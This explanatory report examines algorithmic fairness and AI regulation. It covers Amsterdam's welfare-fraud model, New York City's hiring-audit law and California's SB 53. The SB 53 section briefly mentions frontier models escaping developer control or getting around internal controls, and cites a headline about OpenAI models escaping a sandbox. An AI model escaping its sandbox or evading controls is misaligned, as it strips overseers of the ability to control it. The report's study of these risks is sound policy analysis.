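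FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

In terms of welfare applications, the symbols mean:

- p is the base rate, the share of a group whose applications really need investigating.
- PPV is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged applicants who really need investigating. The false discovery rate is 1 − PPV.
- FNR is the false negative rate, the share of applicants needing investigation whom the model misses.
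- FPR is the false positive rate, as in the table.

The equation follows from counting. In a group of N people, pN need investigating, and the model correctly flags (1−FNR) × pN of them. For each correct flag there are (1−PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying the number of correct flags by this ratio gives the number of wrong flags, and dividing that by the (1−p)N people who do not need investigating gives the false positive rate.

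Suppose a model works equally well for two groups of 1,000 people, with a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4 in each. In group A, the base rate is 30%, so 300 people need investigating. The model catches 180 of them. Because 60% of its flags are correct, it also wrongly flags 120 people, or 17.1% of the 700 who don't need investigating. In group B, the base rate is 10%. The model catches 60 of the 100 people who need investigating and wrongly flags 40 others, or 4.4% of the 900 who don't.

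The city's measure also differs, at 12% for group A and 4% for group B. There are two ways to equalise it without changing the base rates. The model could flag only 100 people in group A, 40 of them wrongly, but it would then miss 80% of those who need investigating. Or it could wrongly flag another 80 people in group B, after which only a third of its flags in that group would be correct. Either change would equalise the city's measure by treating the groups differently on another measure.

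The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal or the model makes no mistakes, but neither was true in Amsterdam. The first version's figures imply that, by the city's labels, 47% of Dutch applicants and 60% of non-Dutch applicants needed investigating. If staff labelled non-Dutch applicants more harshly, bias produced part of that difference, and no calculation on the same labels could show how much.

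Under the equation, a more accurate model can narrow several gaps at once, so Lighthouse Reports overstates the problem by comparing it to whack-a-mole, in which reducing bias on one measure always increases it on another. But a developer who can't improve the accuracy has to choose which measure to prioritize. Chouldechova treats fairness as a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one, so that choice can't be derived from the equation.

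### Reweighting the data

The model's first version was 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones, and nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city had sensibly run the same test on its caseworkers, which developers rarely do, and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

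The team knew that the project would end unless they could correct the model, so they reweighted the training data, making some past cases count more than others. *fairmodels* (2021), which describes a software package for reducing bias, gives Kamiran and Calders's standard formula for such weights. The weight for each combination of group and label is the share of cases it would have if group and label were unrelated, divided by its actual share.

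In an invented set of 1,000 cases, half the applicants are Western and half non-Western, and investigators found a problem with 200 of the Western applicants and 300 of the non-Western ones. If nationality made no difference, each group would have 250 cases with a problem. Each Western case with a problem therefore gets a weight of 250/200, or 1.25, and each non-Western one gets 250/300, or about 0.83. For cases without a problem, the weights are reversed. After weighting, cases with a problem make up half of each group, so the model is less likely to link high risk with characteristics that are common among non-Western applicants.

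Amsterdam changed its weights in the same directions. To do this, it had to use the nationality data it had kept out of the model, because a developer cannot correct a disparity between groups without knowing who belongs to them. But the standard formula is designed to produce statistical parity, while the city judged the outcome by false positive share, and a model can meet one of these standards and still fail the other.

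In testing, the correction worked by the city's own measure. Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same false positive share, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap in the false discovery rate grew substantially. The team had not tried to correct the bias against men, which remained. Full-time parents already had a higher false positive rate than other applicants, and reweighting widened that gap. The city later said it had not checked whether applicants had children.

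Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, wrote to officials that balancing the results by nationality might still leave migrant women worse off, and that balancing them for migrant women might leave out those in certain postcodes. As more characteristics are combined, the number of groups grows quickly and each contains fewer people, which makes bias harder to detect.

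### The pilot and the decision to stop

By spring 2023 the project had passed every formal review, with approval from the city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte. Staff had assessed Smart Check's effects on privacy and human rights, written instructions against relying on it too much, and entered it in the public Algorithm Register. According to the entry, the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics and was better than staff at recognising applications worth investigating.

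The pilot ran during the spring and summer of 2023, though sources disagree about the exact months, and covered nearly 1,600 applications. Smart Check led to more investigations than before, and its flags were right about as often as the caseworkers' had been. The bias had also changed direction:

| Selection method | Nationality: whom it wrongly flagged more often | Sex: whom it wrongly flagged more often |
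|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First version, tested in 2022 | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted version, before the pilot | About equal | Men |
| Reweighted version, in the pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

Lighthouse Reports attributes the excess investigations to the model's threshold of 0.56. That threshold suited training data in which most cases were suspicious, but it was too low for ordinary applicants. The city could easily have raised it. Nobody has established why the bias reversed.

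Chance may have played some part. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women. A gap at least that large would appear about one time in six even if the model had no bias. If the rates were instead 25% and 30.5%, the probability would fall to about one in seventy. A few months of applications could therefore reveal a severe bias but might not be enough to confirm a moderate one.

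The project page on openresearch.amsterdam gives a more positive account of the pilot, in which the model seemed to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and the analysis of bias was inconclusive. But the page gives no figures, whereas Lighthouse Reports published its code and the totals the city had supplied, so the journalists' version deserves more weight. A comparison group would have helped to resolve the disagreement, but according to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced caseworkers' selection during the pilot, which left no current human decisions to compare it with.

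The Algorithm Register marks Smart Check as "out of use". But the entry still described the model as fairer and more accurate than staff after the city's last edit in September 2025, almost two years after the pilot cast doubt on both claims.

De Koning and others wanted perhaps another 12 months to refine the model. In early November 2023, De Zwart formally advised the city to abandon it. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, told the city council that he was stopping the pilot, and in April 2024 the council agreed. The city put the cost at roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

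### Success, technical failure or the wrong project

The decision to stop was arguably a success for the safeguards. The city had said in advance that it would judge the pilot on bias and effectiveness, it measured both, and an official with the power to end the project did so before the model went into regular use. Many governments never run such tests. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to check whether its welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups.

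But most of the safeguards had failed by then. The model had passed review and impact assessments even though it did not work on ordinary applicants. Only the live test showed this, and it subjected real welfare applicants to a faulty model. The standard for stopping the project was also poor. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the project could not meet the condition of preventing unintended discrimination "with certainty", but no model or caseworker could. A better requirement, set before the pilot began, would have specified a fairness measure, a maximum gap and a minimum number of applicants.

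The city then went back to relying on caseworkers, whose selections it had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, called this "a bit like no decision". Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in the process but had postponed it several times by June 2025. Van der Vliet said the Participation Council had always regarded the old process as discriminatory too. If the aim was fairness to applicants, testing the model without correcting the caseworkers' bias achieved only part of it.

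The team trained the model on an unrepresentative sample, set the threshold badly and corrected for nationality alone. A later version could have improved all of these, but with unequal base rates, an imperfect model would still have been unfair by some measure. The most useful improvement would have been to investigate a random sample of applicants and train the model on the results, since that would show how common mistakes are among people whom nobody suspects. But it would also have meant investigating hundreds of people without grounds for suspicion, which the project was supposed to avoid.

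De Zwart and the Participation Council thought the purpose itself was wrong. Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) makes the fullest case for this view. It argues that records of past enforcement reflect past discrimination, and that removing a proxy such as the postcode achieves little because housing, spending and missed medical appointments carry similar information. It also argues that nobody has reliable data on who commits fraud, so agencies rely on indicators such as unintentional mistakes in benefit claims. Amnesty International does not accept a comparison with random selection as adequate proof that a system works, and wants evidence that it benefits society.

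Smart Check supports some of Amnesty International's criticisms. Its label mixed mistakes with fraud, and leaving out sensitive variables did not prevent bias. But Amnesty also holds that such systems inevitably target groups that have suffered discrimination. The pilot doesn't fit that claim well, because the model came to wrongly flag Dutch nationals more often than foreigners. It is better evidence that developers cannot predict whom a corrected model will harm.

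The argument about proportionality holds regardless of which group the model treats worse. Even a model with equal error rates would have scored every applicant to find the roughly 3% whose applications were fraudulent. Whether that is acceptable is a political question, and the city spent years refining the model before putting it to elected councillors.

### The Dutch debate in 2026

Bodaar said in 2025 that the city would not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again, but other Dutch public bodies still profile people. In May 2026 the state commission on discrimination and racism (Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme) called on the government to stop its current data-driven profiling. The commission's *Principes voor profilering* (2026) argues that agencies present profiling as a technical choice when it is a choice about how the state treats its citizens. It also criticises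 the Algorithm Register as incomplete, since agencies decide for themselves what to enter.

The commission would replace profiling with random checks or checks on everyone. Ghebreab, who co-chaired its work on the subject, says in UvA's *Risk profiling by the government* (2026) that research shows random sampling is at least as effective. Amsterdam's figures give some reason to doubt this. If 300 of 10,000 applications are fraudulent and the city checks 700 at random, it will find about 21 of the 300. Caseworkers who select 700 find a problem in somewhat under half of them, although many of those problems will be honest mistakes. Random checks would find much less unless the city made far more of them, but every group would have the same chance of being investigated. Until 2007, Amsterdam did check everyone, by sending officials to visit each applicant at home.

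If the government continues profiling, the commission wants it to show beforehand that the method is effective and has no discriminatory effects, and to keep monitoring it. An agency that takes this literally will have the same difficulty being certain that Amsterdam had.

Amnesty International wants a legal ban on these systems and demands that public bodies stop using them even before a ban takes effect (van Trigt, *Amnesty International*, 2026). In June, Beckerman asked the government to carry out the commission's recommendations (*Motie van het lid Beckerman*, 2026). In July, Heerma told the Dutch Senate that the cabinet would reply to the recommendations when it responded to the commission's final report (*Brief van de minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties*, 2026).

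## Fairness by annual audit: New York City's hiring law

Amsterdam chose to test its welfare model for bias, but New York City requires employers that use certain kinds of hiring software to have an independent auditor test it every year. The City Council passed this requirement, Local Law 144, in November 2021. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) describes the law as the first of its kind in the United States. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing it on 5 July 2023, after two delays and two rounds of draft rules.

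On paper, the law has almost every part of a requirement, but it sets no standard for how fair the software has to be.

### What employers and developers must do

The law covers software that gives a score, classification or recommendation, if an employer uses it to screen people for jobs or promotions in the city. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021), which includes DCWP's rule for applying the law, lists a tool that screens résumés and one that scores applicants for "culture fit" as examples. Spreadsheets and spam filters are exempt.

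The software must also "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under DCWP's rule, it does so only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors. If an employer gives the software's score 30% of the weight and an interviewer's rating 40%, the law doesn't cover this use, even if the score decides many close cases.

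An employer that is covered has four main duties:

| Duty | When | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Bias audit by an independent auditor | Within the year before any use of the tool | Results by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two |
| Summary on the employer's website | Before use, and until six months after the last use | Audit date, source of the data, figures for each group, number of people whose group is unknown, and the date the employer began using the tool |
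| Notice to candidates who live in the city | At least ten business days before use | That the employer will use the tool, what it will assess, and how to request an alternative |
| Information about data | On the website, with more within 30 days of a written request | What data the tool uses, where they come from and how long the employer keeps them |

The notice can be a page on the employer's website. It must explain how to request an alternative process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one, so a candidate who objects to the software may have to apply elsewhere.

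The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) gives a theoretical maximum of $547,500 a year. The total could be higher if each candidate who received no notice counts as a separate violation, which the law leaves unclear.

All these duties fall on employers and employment agencies. The developer that built and sold the tool has none, although it may commission an audit to reassure customers. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) attributes this to the city's limited power over developers, few of which are likely to be based there, and to employment law, which generally applies to whoever makes the hiring decision. As a result, employers are responsible for software that most of them did not build and cannot inspect.

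### How the audit measures bias

For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor calculates two figures for each group:

selection rate = number selected ÷ number who applied

impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the highest selection rate of any group

Suppose a tool selects 60 of 200 applicants in one group and 30 of 150 in another. The selection rates are 30% and 20%, so the second group's impact ratio is 20 ÷ 30, or about 0.67.

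Other tools give each applicant a score. The auditor finds the median score of all applicants and works out each group's scoring rate, the share of its members who scored above the median. A group's impact ratio is its scoring rate divided by the highest scoring rate of any group.

These ratios compare outcomes between groups, as statistical parity does, so a tool can do well on them and badly on the other measures Amsterdam considered. They also don't measure whether the tool picks good employees, so software that chose people at random would usually score close to 1 for every large group.

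American employers already knew this calculation from the four-fifths rule, which federal agencies use to decide which hiring practices to scrutinize. If a group's selection rate is less than four-fifths (0.8) of the highest group's rate, the agencies generally treat the gap as evidence of "adverse impact", and the employer needs to justify its method. The ratio of 0.67 in the example is below this threshold. But the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on workplace discrimination, calls the rule "merely a rule of thumb". A ratio below 0.8 does not prove discrimination, and an employer can still be sued if its ratio is higher.

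Local Law 144 does not set a minimum impact ratio, whether 0.8 or any other figure. In one of DCWP's worked examples, the "culture fit" software scores 75% of Hispanic men above the median but only 25% of Asian women, which gives Asian women an impact ratio of 0.33. The employer could publish that figure and keep using the software without breaking Local Law 144, though it might well face a claim under other discrimination laws.

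The example also shows why the audit has to combine sex with race. Women as a whole have a ratio of 0.82, so a test by sex alone would have raised no concern under the four-fifths rule.

But combining the categories produces some very small groups. In DCWP's other example, the tool selects seven of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79. One more selection would have raised the ratio to 0.90. Auditors may therefore leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as long as they publish the group's numbers and their reason. Wright and colleagues found that published reports omitted a fifth of all ratios under this exemption, mostly for Indigenous groups. The exemption avoids misleading figures, but people in the omitted groups learn almost nothing from the audit.

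A more serious weakness is the use of the median, because few employers interview half of their applicants. Suppose two groups of 100 people each have 50 members above the median. Both have a scoring rate of 50%, so the impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 16 of them belong to the first group, the selection rates are 16% and 4%. The ratio of interview rates is then 0.25, and the audit would not show it.

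The audit required by Local Law 144 also does not test for age or disability bias. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a tutoring company that settled a case with the EEOC, which had accused it of using software to reject women over 55 and men over 60.

### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students at Cornell University look for the required documents on employers' websites. The students acted as job seekers and spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. Across 391 employers, the researchers confirmed 18 audit reports and 13 notices, and 11 employers had published both. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit.

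A missing audit does not prove that an employer broke the law. The employer may use no such software, or may use it in a way that falls outside DCWP's three situations. It may also have put the report where a student could not find it, or have paid for an audit and kept the result private. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but cannot tell how many of the others should have. Of the 26 employers that replied when the researchers wrote to them, 23 said the law did not apply to them, and some were probably right. The sample also came mostly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it is weak evidence about warehouses or shops.

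Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8, but these reports are probably not typical. Auditors told Groves and colleagues that many hiring tools, perhaps most, have ratios below 0.8. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer had taken down a report with low ratios before the students began their search.

Employers have a reason to hide poor results. A published ratio of 0.6 could help a rejected applicant or the EEOC bring a case that costs far more than the city's fine. An employer that publishes nothing risks only the fine, and Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, knew of no enforcement action by DCWP.

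Gerchick and colleagues gathered every audit they could find up to early November 2024, 116 audits in 44 reports. They found that 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. The apparent contradiction with the earlier result comes mostly from counting audits instead of ratios. A full audit has 23 ratios, so if low ratios occurred at random at the rate Wright and colleagues found, about two in five audits would contain at least one.

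The published ratios are also uncertain, because 83% of the audits lacked the sex or race of some applicants. In the earlier example, suppose another 50 applicants had not stated their race. If all of them belonged to the second group and the tool rejected them all, that group's selection rate would be 30 out of 200, or 15%, and its impact ratio would fall from 0.67 to 0.5. If the tool selected them all, the ratio would rise to 1.33. Gerchick and colleagues applied the same reasoning to the real audits and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. They acknowledge that the applicants with missing data are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that these applicants had the same mix of groups as the known applicants, the figure was 28%.

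Some audits had little connection with real hiring. An auditor may use test data when there are too few real applicants for a meaningful result, and 16% of the reports did so. At least one auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. Such a test tends to give every group a similar result, however the software treats real applicants.

### Auditors, clients and developers

DCWP's independence rule bars anyone who has helped to use, develop or distribute the tool from auditing it. During the audit, the auditor may not work for the employer or the developer, or have a significant financial interest in either. But the employer can choose and pay its auditor, and no recognised professional standard governs these audits.

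Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other experts between July and December 2023. The interviewees disagreed about what an independent auditor may do. Some auditors also sold advice on preparing for an audit or reducing bias. Other interviewees thought that auditors could not judge a client independently if they also advised it, and two pointed out that American law forbids financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. One auditor said that working closely with clients on their data made a better audit possible. Help with record-keeping seems compatible with independence, but an auditor who helps to redesign a tool would then be assessing their own work. A few employers had apparently had another of their own departments do the audit, which the final rule does not allow.

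Getting the data was often harder than doing the calculations. Developers may hold the records of how a tool scored applicants, but Local Law 144 does not require them to share these because it places every duty on the employer. Some developers withheld records to protect trade secrets or sensitive data, and confidentiality agreements with employers also hindered access. One auditor called the developer's cooperation "one of the biggest obstacles" for clients trying to comply.

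Auditors also have a lot of freedom in choosing the data. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, note that an audit may exclude particular periods if the summary discloses this, and that the rules let the auditor decide what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An auditor told Groves and colleagues that someone acting in bad faith "could very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". One client had no data on gender and assumed that half its applicants were women. Some auditors guessed applicants' race or sex from their names, although the rules forbid it. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), whose company Eticas makes software for these audits, also list unreliable data among the law's problems in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*.

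The interviews are limited evidence because some auditors with published reports declined to take part, and some of the researchers belonged to organisations that had campaigned over the draft rules. But most of the auditors sold services that the law had created a market for, so they had little reason to exaggerate its faults. They also described benefits. One said the audits gave companies a single document describing their AI system, and another said staff outside the technical teams came to feel entitled to a say in how their company used AI.

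### Two complaints in two years

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of DCWP's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025. The review called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a technology supplier's summary, gives the main figures:

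| What the Comptroller examined | Result |
|---|---|
| Complaints that DCWP received about hiring tools | 2 |
| Test calls by the Comptroller's staff that reached the right place | 3 of 12 |
| Problems that DCWP found when it reviewed 32 companies | 1 |
| Possible problems that the Comptroller's staff found at the same companies | At least 17 |

DCWP relied mainly on complaints, which suit this law badly because applicants can complain only if they know software assessed them, and they would normally learn this from the notice. An employer that breaks the law completely, with no audit, summary or notice, is therefore the least likely to attract a complaint. Even well-informed applicants who called the city had a poor chance of reaching anyone who could help.

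DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that DCWP agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. DCI carries out bias audits, so it would gain from stricter enforcement. City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) covers a second Comptroller's report, which concerns the city government's own use of AI and does not update these figures.

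DCWP has become more forceful in 2026. Its commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. According to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), during Levine's first ten months Mayor Zohran Mamdani increased the agency's budget and staff, and a new Research and Analytics Division expanded its capacity for data-driven investigations. Levine's early priorities have included algorithmic decision-making, pricing, subscriptions and workers' rights. WilmerHale advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before DCWP contacts them. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) described the city as moving from warnings about AI to a more concrete strategy.

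DCWP now has more means to enforce Local Law 144, and employers' lawyers are taking the risk more seriously. It is less clear how much of the new capacity has gone to policing hiring tools, or whether any employer has paid a fine. Reviewing the same 32 companies again would be a cheap way to find out whether employers have changed their behaviour.

### Too narrow, or never enforced?

Many critics blame the law's wording. During the consultation on the draft rules, civil society groups wanted to remove the phrase "substantially assist" because they expected employers to use it to declare themselves exempt. Developers and hiring platforms, which thought the law too broad and burdensome, wanted to keep it. The phrase stayed, and DCWP defined it narrowly. Two employers can now use identical software on similar applicants, and only the one that gives the software's score more weight than any other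 factor needs an audit. As the civil society groups had predicted, 23 of the 26 employers that replied to Wright and colleagues said the law did not apply to them.

The Comptroller's figures suggest that poor inspection was a more immediate failure than the law's wording, and it is also easier to correct. DCWP and the Comptroller's staff applied the same law to the same companies, but DCWP found one problem and the Comptroller's staff found at least 17.

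But the two explanations are connected, because the narrow definition makes the law hard to enforce. The Comptroller's staff found only possible breaches, and any of the employers involved could reply that its recruiters give another criterion more weight than the software's score. To disprove this, DCWP would need internal records of how recruiters made their decisions, and the law doesn't require employers to file anything with the city. Wright and colleagues say the law gives DCWP no power to investigate on its own initiative. WilmerHale says the commissioner can issue subpoenas, but its account mainly concerns the city's consumer protection law.

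Wright and colleagues would define the covered tools by their purpose, so that any system that scores or ranks applicants would need an audit, regardless of how much weight the employer says it gives the result. They also want a central public collection of audits. A smaller change could remove much of the uncertainty. The city could require employers that use scoring software but consider themselves exempt to file a short statement explaining why. Failing to file would then be a violation, and DCWP could check a sample of the statements against companies' records.

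Perfect enforcement of the present law would produce more published ratios, but it would not stop an employer from using a tool with a ratio of 0.33. It would also increase the legal risk for employers that report such a figure honestly. A minimum ratio would bar such tools. Wright and colleagues favour one, though they concede that any number would be arbitrary. The rule would also need an allowance for small groups, and developers would be tempted to adjust their tools until the tools barely passed.

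One employer told the researchers that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City to comply with the law. That reduces bias only if its human recruiters are fairer than the software, and the example of Amsterdam's caseworkers shows that nobody should assume they are. Local Law 144 does not require human recruiters to be tested, so a candidate who reads a poor impact ratio cannot tell whether a person would have treated them better.

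Illinois regulates the outcome instead. Cunningham and Witt (2026) report that since January 2026 the state's Human Rights Act has prohibited discriminatory uses of AI in employment decisions and required employers to give notice that they use it. An Illinois employer whose software discriminates is therefore breaking the law, while under New York City's law a discriminatory result is not itself a violation. But Illinois does not require a published audit, so a rejected applicant there has to find evidence of discrimination some other way.

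## Responsibility for the most advanced models: California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, better known as SB 53, requires each large company that builds the most powerful general-purpose models to write its own safety rules, and the state can fine the company for breaking them. New York City's hiring law, by contrast, prescribes one test for every covered employer. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Until then, the companies had mostly made unenforceable promises to governments.

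### The White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made eight commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to have testers attack their models to find dangerous behaviour, to protect unreleased weights from theft, and to report publicly on their models' capabilities and limitations.

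In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence that the 16 companies were keeping these promises. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording, and searched for documents the companies had released by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator. The two agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. Wang and colleagues blame much of the disagreement on vague wording. For instance, the companies had committed "generally" to protecting children, which could mean blocking abusive images or supervising how young children use chatbots.

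On average, the companies earned 53% of the points. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%. All 16 companies described their models' capabilities, which also helps to sell them. But only Google and Inflection showed that they had empowered their trust and safety teams, and only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements for sharing non-public information with the government. The companies scored lowest on the security of model weights, averaging 17%.

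These figures do not measure what share of their promises the companies kept. Only one of the eight commitments called for public reporting, so a company with excellent security could score zero for not disclosing it, even though it might have had good reason not to. Other scores were generous. Companies whose models produce no audio or images got full marks for watermarking audio and images. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there.

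The study is more convincing about the design of the commitments. The White House never specified what evidence would show that a company had kept a promise, and it set up no way to monitor compliance. Wang and colleagues had to create their own criteria, more than a year after the first companies signed.

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, companies made further promises about safety frameworks, which are documents in which a developer sets out the dangerous abilities it looks for in its models and what it will do if it finds them. SB 53 made these frameworks compulsory for the largest developers.

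### Duties in the statute

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A company that has trained or started training such a model is a frontier developer. If the company and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year, it is a large frontier developer and has more duties.

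Most of the duties concern catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The definition includes only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user. The law does not cover the biased selection that Amsterdam and New York tried to measure.

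| Duty | Who owes it | When | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and comply with it | Large frontier developers | Review every year; publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days | The public |
| Publish a report on the model's intended uses, restrictions, languages and release date | All frontier developers | By the day of release of a new or substantially modified frontier model | The public |
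| Add summaries of risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators | Large frontier developers | In the same report | The public |
| Summarise assessments of catastrophic risk from using models inside the company | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovery | California's Office of Emergency Services |
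| Report incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury | All frontier developers | Within 24 hours of discovering the risk | A suitable authority, such as the police |

The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten topics, including the thresholds at which an ability becomes dangerous, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights, and the risk that a model the company uses internally will get around the controls on it. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish. They must explain the redactions as far as they safely can and keep the full text for five years, so an investigator could later read it.

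SB 53 also makes part of integrity a legal duty. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. A large developer may not mislead people about whether it follows its framework. The ban does not cover statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

A violation can carry a penalty of up to $1 million, depending on its severity, and only the state's attorney general can sue to collect it. The maximum is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company that barely qualifies as large, and it is trivial for the biggest developers. Smaller companies that train a frontier model must also report incidents, but the penalty clause applies only to large developers, so it sets no fine for smaller ones that fail to report.

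### Holding companies to their own words

SB 53 makes a company's framework binding once the company publishes it. If a large developer writes in its framework that outside testers will examine every new model before release, and then releases one that no outsider has examined, the attorney general can sue the company for failing to comply with its own framework, whereas critics could only have complained under the White House commitments.

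The argument for this arrangement is that the companies know most about the risks and legislators cannot keep up with the technology. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by experts Governor Gavin Newsom convened, called the approach "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and 12 co-authors, 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, describes how rules made too early may entrench bad policy and rules made too late leave people exposed. Letting companies design their own practices and publish the evidence should give legislators a better basis for rules. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* also praises the law's use of disclosure instead of fixed technical requirements. New York's hiring audits support the argument, because only a change in the rules could replace their flawed median test.

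But a company can protect itself by promising less. If the developer in the example had written that it "may involve outside testers where appropriate", it could have released the untested model without breaking its framework. SB 53 requires a framework to describe how the company approaches each topic but sets no minimum for what the company must do. A company can also weaken a promise later if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. For up to a month, then, it could be following rules that the public has not seen, and the statute sets no standard for the justification.

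According to a Future of Life Institute assessment cited in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if they came close to certain danger points. SB 53 would at least make such a change visible and require the company to explain it.

The other objection, made in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), is that the law has no systematic way of checking compliance, so enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Ziosi and co-authors say the approach empowers government bodies to verify companies' claims. The statute fits the critics' description better, because it gives no agency the power to inspect a developer or test a model, although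 the attorney general can subpoena documents during an investigation.

An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required annual outside audits, but Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists other provisions that the 2025 bill left out, including a requirement that developers be able to shut a model down completely, which critics had called technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development.

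Some developers arrange outside checks voluntarily. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of a risk report that Anthropic issued in February 2026. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, such as Anthropic's internal tests and monitoring. Anthropic gave METR a draft of its own internal review and answered more than two dozen questions. Someone with only the published report could not have done the same check, and SB 53 does not require companies to allow such checks.

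Letting companies decide what their frameworks contain is defensible while nobody agrees on the right tests, but it is much harder to defend letting them decide whether anyone checks their compliance. Without prescribing any safety measures, the state could require companies to have an outsider verify their compliance every year.

### Counting to 10^26

Another problem is that SB 53's threshold seems to exclude most of the models from one leading developer, Anthropic. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations in training.

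That depends on how one counts. The statute adds the original training run to any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes that the developer makes to an earlier model. (Reinforcement learning is training by reward for good results.) Take a developer that spends 6 × 10^25 operations on a base model and 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. The total of 9 × 10^25 is below the threshold. If it then builds a successor by training the same model for another 2 × 10^25 operations, the successor's total is

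6 × 10^25 + 3 × 10^25 + 2 × 10^25 = 1.1 × 10^26,

and SB 53 covers it, although the new work took only a fifth of the threshold. So if Kaplan's figures leave out the training that a model inherited from its predecessor, some of those Claude models may still be frontier models in law. If the figures include it, they are not.

A company becomes a frontier developer once it has trained, or started training, one model above the threshold, even if most of its models are below it. But its framework, release reports and incident reports have to cover only its frontier models. Under the statute, developers are "encouraged, but not required" to report incidents involving other models. The whistleblower rules are broader, since they protect certain employees who warn of catastrophic risk from any of a frontier developer's general-purpose models.

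Outsiders cannot easily tell which models the law covers. SB 53 does not require developers to publish how much computation they used, and Kaplan wrote that public estimates for Claude have typically been too high. So if a model comes out without a release report, the public can't know whether the developer broke the law or didn't have to publish one. New York's hiring law has the same weakness.

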